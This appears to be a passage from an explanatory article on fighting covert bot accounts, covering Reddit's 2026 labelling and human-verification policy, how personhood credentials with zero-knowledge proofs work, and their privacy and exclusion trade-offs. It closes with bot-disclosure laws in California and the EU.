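Reddit's newer policy relies on labels and devices instead of puzzles. Huffman announced it on 25 March 2026 under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Developers can register automated accounts to get an "App" label. Help Net Security reported that programs built on Reddit's own developer platform get a separate label, and that Reddit encourages people to use different accounts for automation and personal posts. Moderators who run scripts from their personal accounts could otherwise have those accounts labelled.

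If an undeclared account looks automated, Reddit may ask its owner to show that a human is there, and may restrict the account if the owner fails. The lightest check is a passkey, a secret key that the owner typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. PPC Land notes that one person can use passkeys for several accounts, so they don't prove that each account belongs to a different person. Reddit also considered third-party services such as World ID, which checks that each person enrols only once. Reddit regards government ID as the least desirable option and uses it only where the law requires.

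The human check can only catch fake accounts that Reddit's software has already flagged. If the software flags 10% of covert bots, even a perfect check will stop no more than 10% of them. The check's main advantage is that it makes false positives less harmful. In the earlier example of a forum with 1,000,000 accounts, the detector wrongly flagged 9,900 genuine ones. If the forum banned every flagged account, it would lose all 9,900. If it asked their owners to use a passkey instead and 5% couldn't or wouldn't, it would lose about 500. The forum could then flag accounts on weaker evidence, although a puppetmaster with a phone would also pass the check.

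Some Reddit users worried about who would have to take the check. Reddit planned to treat comments calling someone a bot as a signal, so people could try to trigger checks on members they disagree with. PPC Land found no specific safeguard against this in Huffman's post.

There is little evidence of how well the policy has worked. At launch, Reddit used only on-device methods such as passkeys and Face ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. By November, Novaknown listed World ID among the options and reported that Reddit still checked only accounts it suspected. The spam figures Reddit announced over the summer don't show how many accounts it had asked to verify or how many had passed. Sellers were still advertising new accounts for 9 cents seven months after the policy began, so the checks have not made new accounts scarce.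 Without a price from before March, though, nobody can tell whether they have become more expensive.

Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed verification because a researcher ran each one. They probably would have passed a passkey check, since a small team could have used passkeys for all 34 accounts. A check that allowed only one account per person would have been a much bigger obstacle.

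### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed such a check in *Personhood credentials*. A personhood credential is a digital token that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are.

1. The issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It might do this in person, from an identity document or with a biometric scan.
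2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number and keeps it. The issuer adds a scrambled version of the number to its register of valid credentials.
3. When the holder joins a forum, the phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical demonstration that it knows a secret matching some entry in the register. The proof doesn't reveal the secret or the entry.
4. The phone also sends a code calculated from the secret and the forum's name, and proves that it calculated the code correctly. The forum stores the code with the account.

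The code can be written as:

code = H(secret, forum name)

H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If Greg tries to open a second account with the same credential, his phone produces the same code, so the forum can refuse him. His code on another forum is completely different, so the two forums can't compare codes to find out that they share a member. The issuer knows that Greg has a credential but can't see where he uses it.

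This provides the central authority that Douceur showed was necessary to prevent Sybil attacks. The authority doesn't have to be a single organisation, and Adler and colleagues favour several issuers so that none has too much power. But if a forum accepts five issuers that don't compare their records, one person could open five accounts.

The checks in use in 2026 provide only some of these properties.

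| Check | What it shows | Can it limit accounts per person? | What the forum learns about identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | Somebody has access to a phone number | Barely, since numbers can cost a few cents | The phone number |
| Passkey or Face ID | Somebody probably unlocked a device | No | Nothing |
| World ID | The account's owner enrolled with an iris scan | Yes, if the forum asks for a one-person code | Nothing beyond the code |
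| Government ID through a third party | Somebody presented a valid document | Yes, if the third party reports repeat use | Nothing, if the third party keeps the details |

### What a credential would stop

A one-account limit would stop Greg unless he borrowed a credential, and it would not affect Marta, which is the right result for both. It would not stop Dana, who has only one account. The owner of "oldgold88" could attach a real credential to the script and keep it running, because a credential shows that a person enrolled, but not who or what writes the posts afterwards.

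Puppetmasters can also rent other people's credentials. TechCrunch reported in May 2023 that a black market in World ID credentials had already appeared in China. Issuers can make renting harder by asking holders to repeat a face scan from time to time, but a paid holder can do the scan.

Even so, renting costs money. If each credential in the mattress example rented for $20, replacing the price of the account, the campaign would cost $2,990 at the original ban rate, about seven times as much as before. Bans would also do more damage, because a banned holder could not rejoin the forum with the same credential. A government or a large company could still afford this, but many spammers could not. Paying people like Dana directly for recommendations would again be cheaper.

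The benefit also depends on how many members must present a credential. If a forum asks only suspicious accounts for one, puppetmasters can escape the limit by keeping their accounts from looking suspicious. Asking everyone applies the limit even to sockpuppets that no detector would notice, but it also raises all the objections to the system.

### Privacy and exclusion

The main privacy objection is that enrolment requires somebody to collect a document or a body scan, and people can't replace their irises after a leak. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project behind World ID, then called Worldcoin, to temporarily stop collecting such data in Spain. Supporters reply that an issuer can delete the scan and keep only a protected code that identifies repeat applicants, but users still have to trust the issuer to do that. Several Reddit users said they would leave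 the site if it made identity checks compulsory, according to PPC Land.

A strict limit also prevents legitimate uses of second accounts, such as discussing programming under one name and an illness or one's sexuality under another. A forum can allow for this by including a number in the calculation, so that each credential produces, say, three unrelated codes. Members could then have three accounts that even the forum can't link through the credential, although Greg could also have three.

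Others could not join at all. Some people have no identity documents, live far from an enrolment centre or can't use a particular scanner, and a government could refuse credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues recognise these dangers and recommend having several issuers and alternative ways to enrol. This would help, but each added issuer or enrolment method also gives puppetmasters another system to exploit, and they will choose the weakest. For members of Kingsbury's Mastodon server who keep their sexuality private, even a small risk of exposure might outweigh the benefit of less spam.

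### Laws that make bots identify themselves

Some governments require automated accounts to identify themselves. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It covers only large sites and accounts whose posts are all or almost all automated. The law probably would not have covered the Zurich accounts, because they were not selling anything or seeking votes, and a researcher approved every comment.

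Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply in August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to write published text that informs the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A company that checks its AI-written mattress comments before posting them may therefore not have to say under this article that AI wrote them, but it would still have to follow the rules on paid endorsements.

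These laws affect honest operators most, because a regulator has to find an undeclared bot before it can punish the owner, who may be anonymous or abroad. A company with a name, an office and a reputation is much more likely to comply than a puppetmaster who already breaks a forum's rules.

Honest operators can still help with detection by labelling their automated accounts. Suppose a forum has 1,000 automated accounts, of which 900 are harmless tools and 100 belong to spammers. A perfect detector of automation would flag all 1,000, but only 10% of them would belong to spammers. If the owners of 890 harmless accounts label them, 110 unlabelled accounts remain, and 91% of those belong to spammers. The forum could then restrict unlabelled automated accounts with much less risk of shutting down something useful, provided its software can recognise automation.
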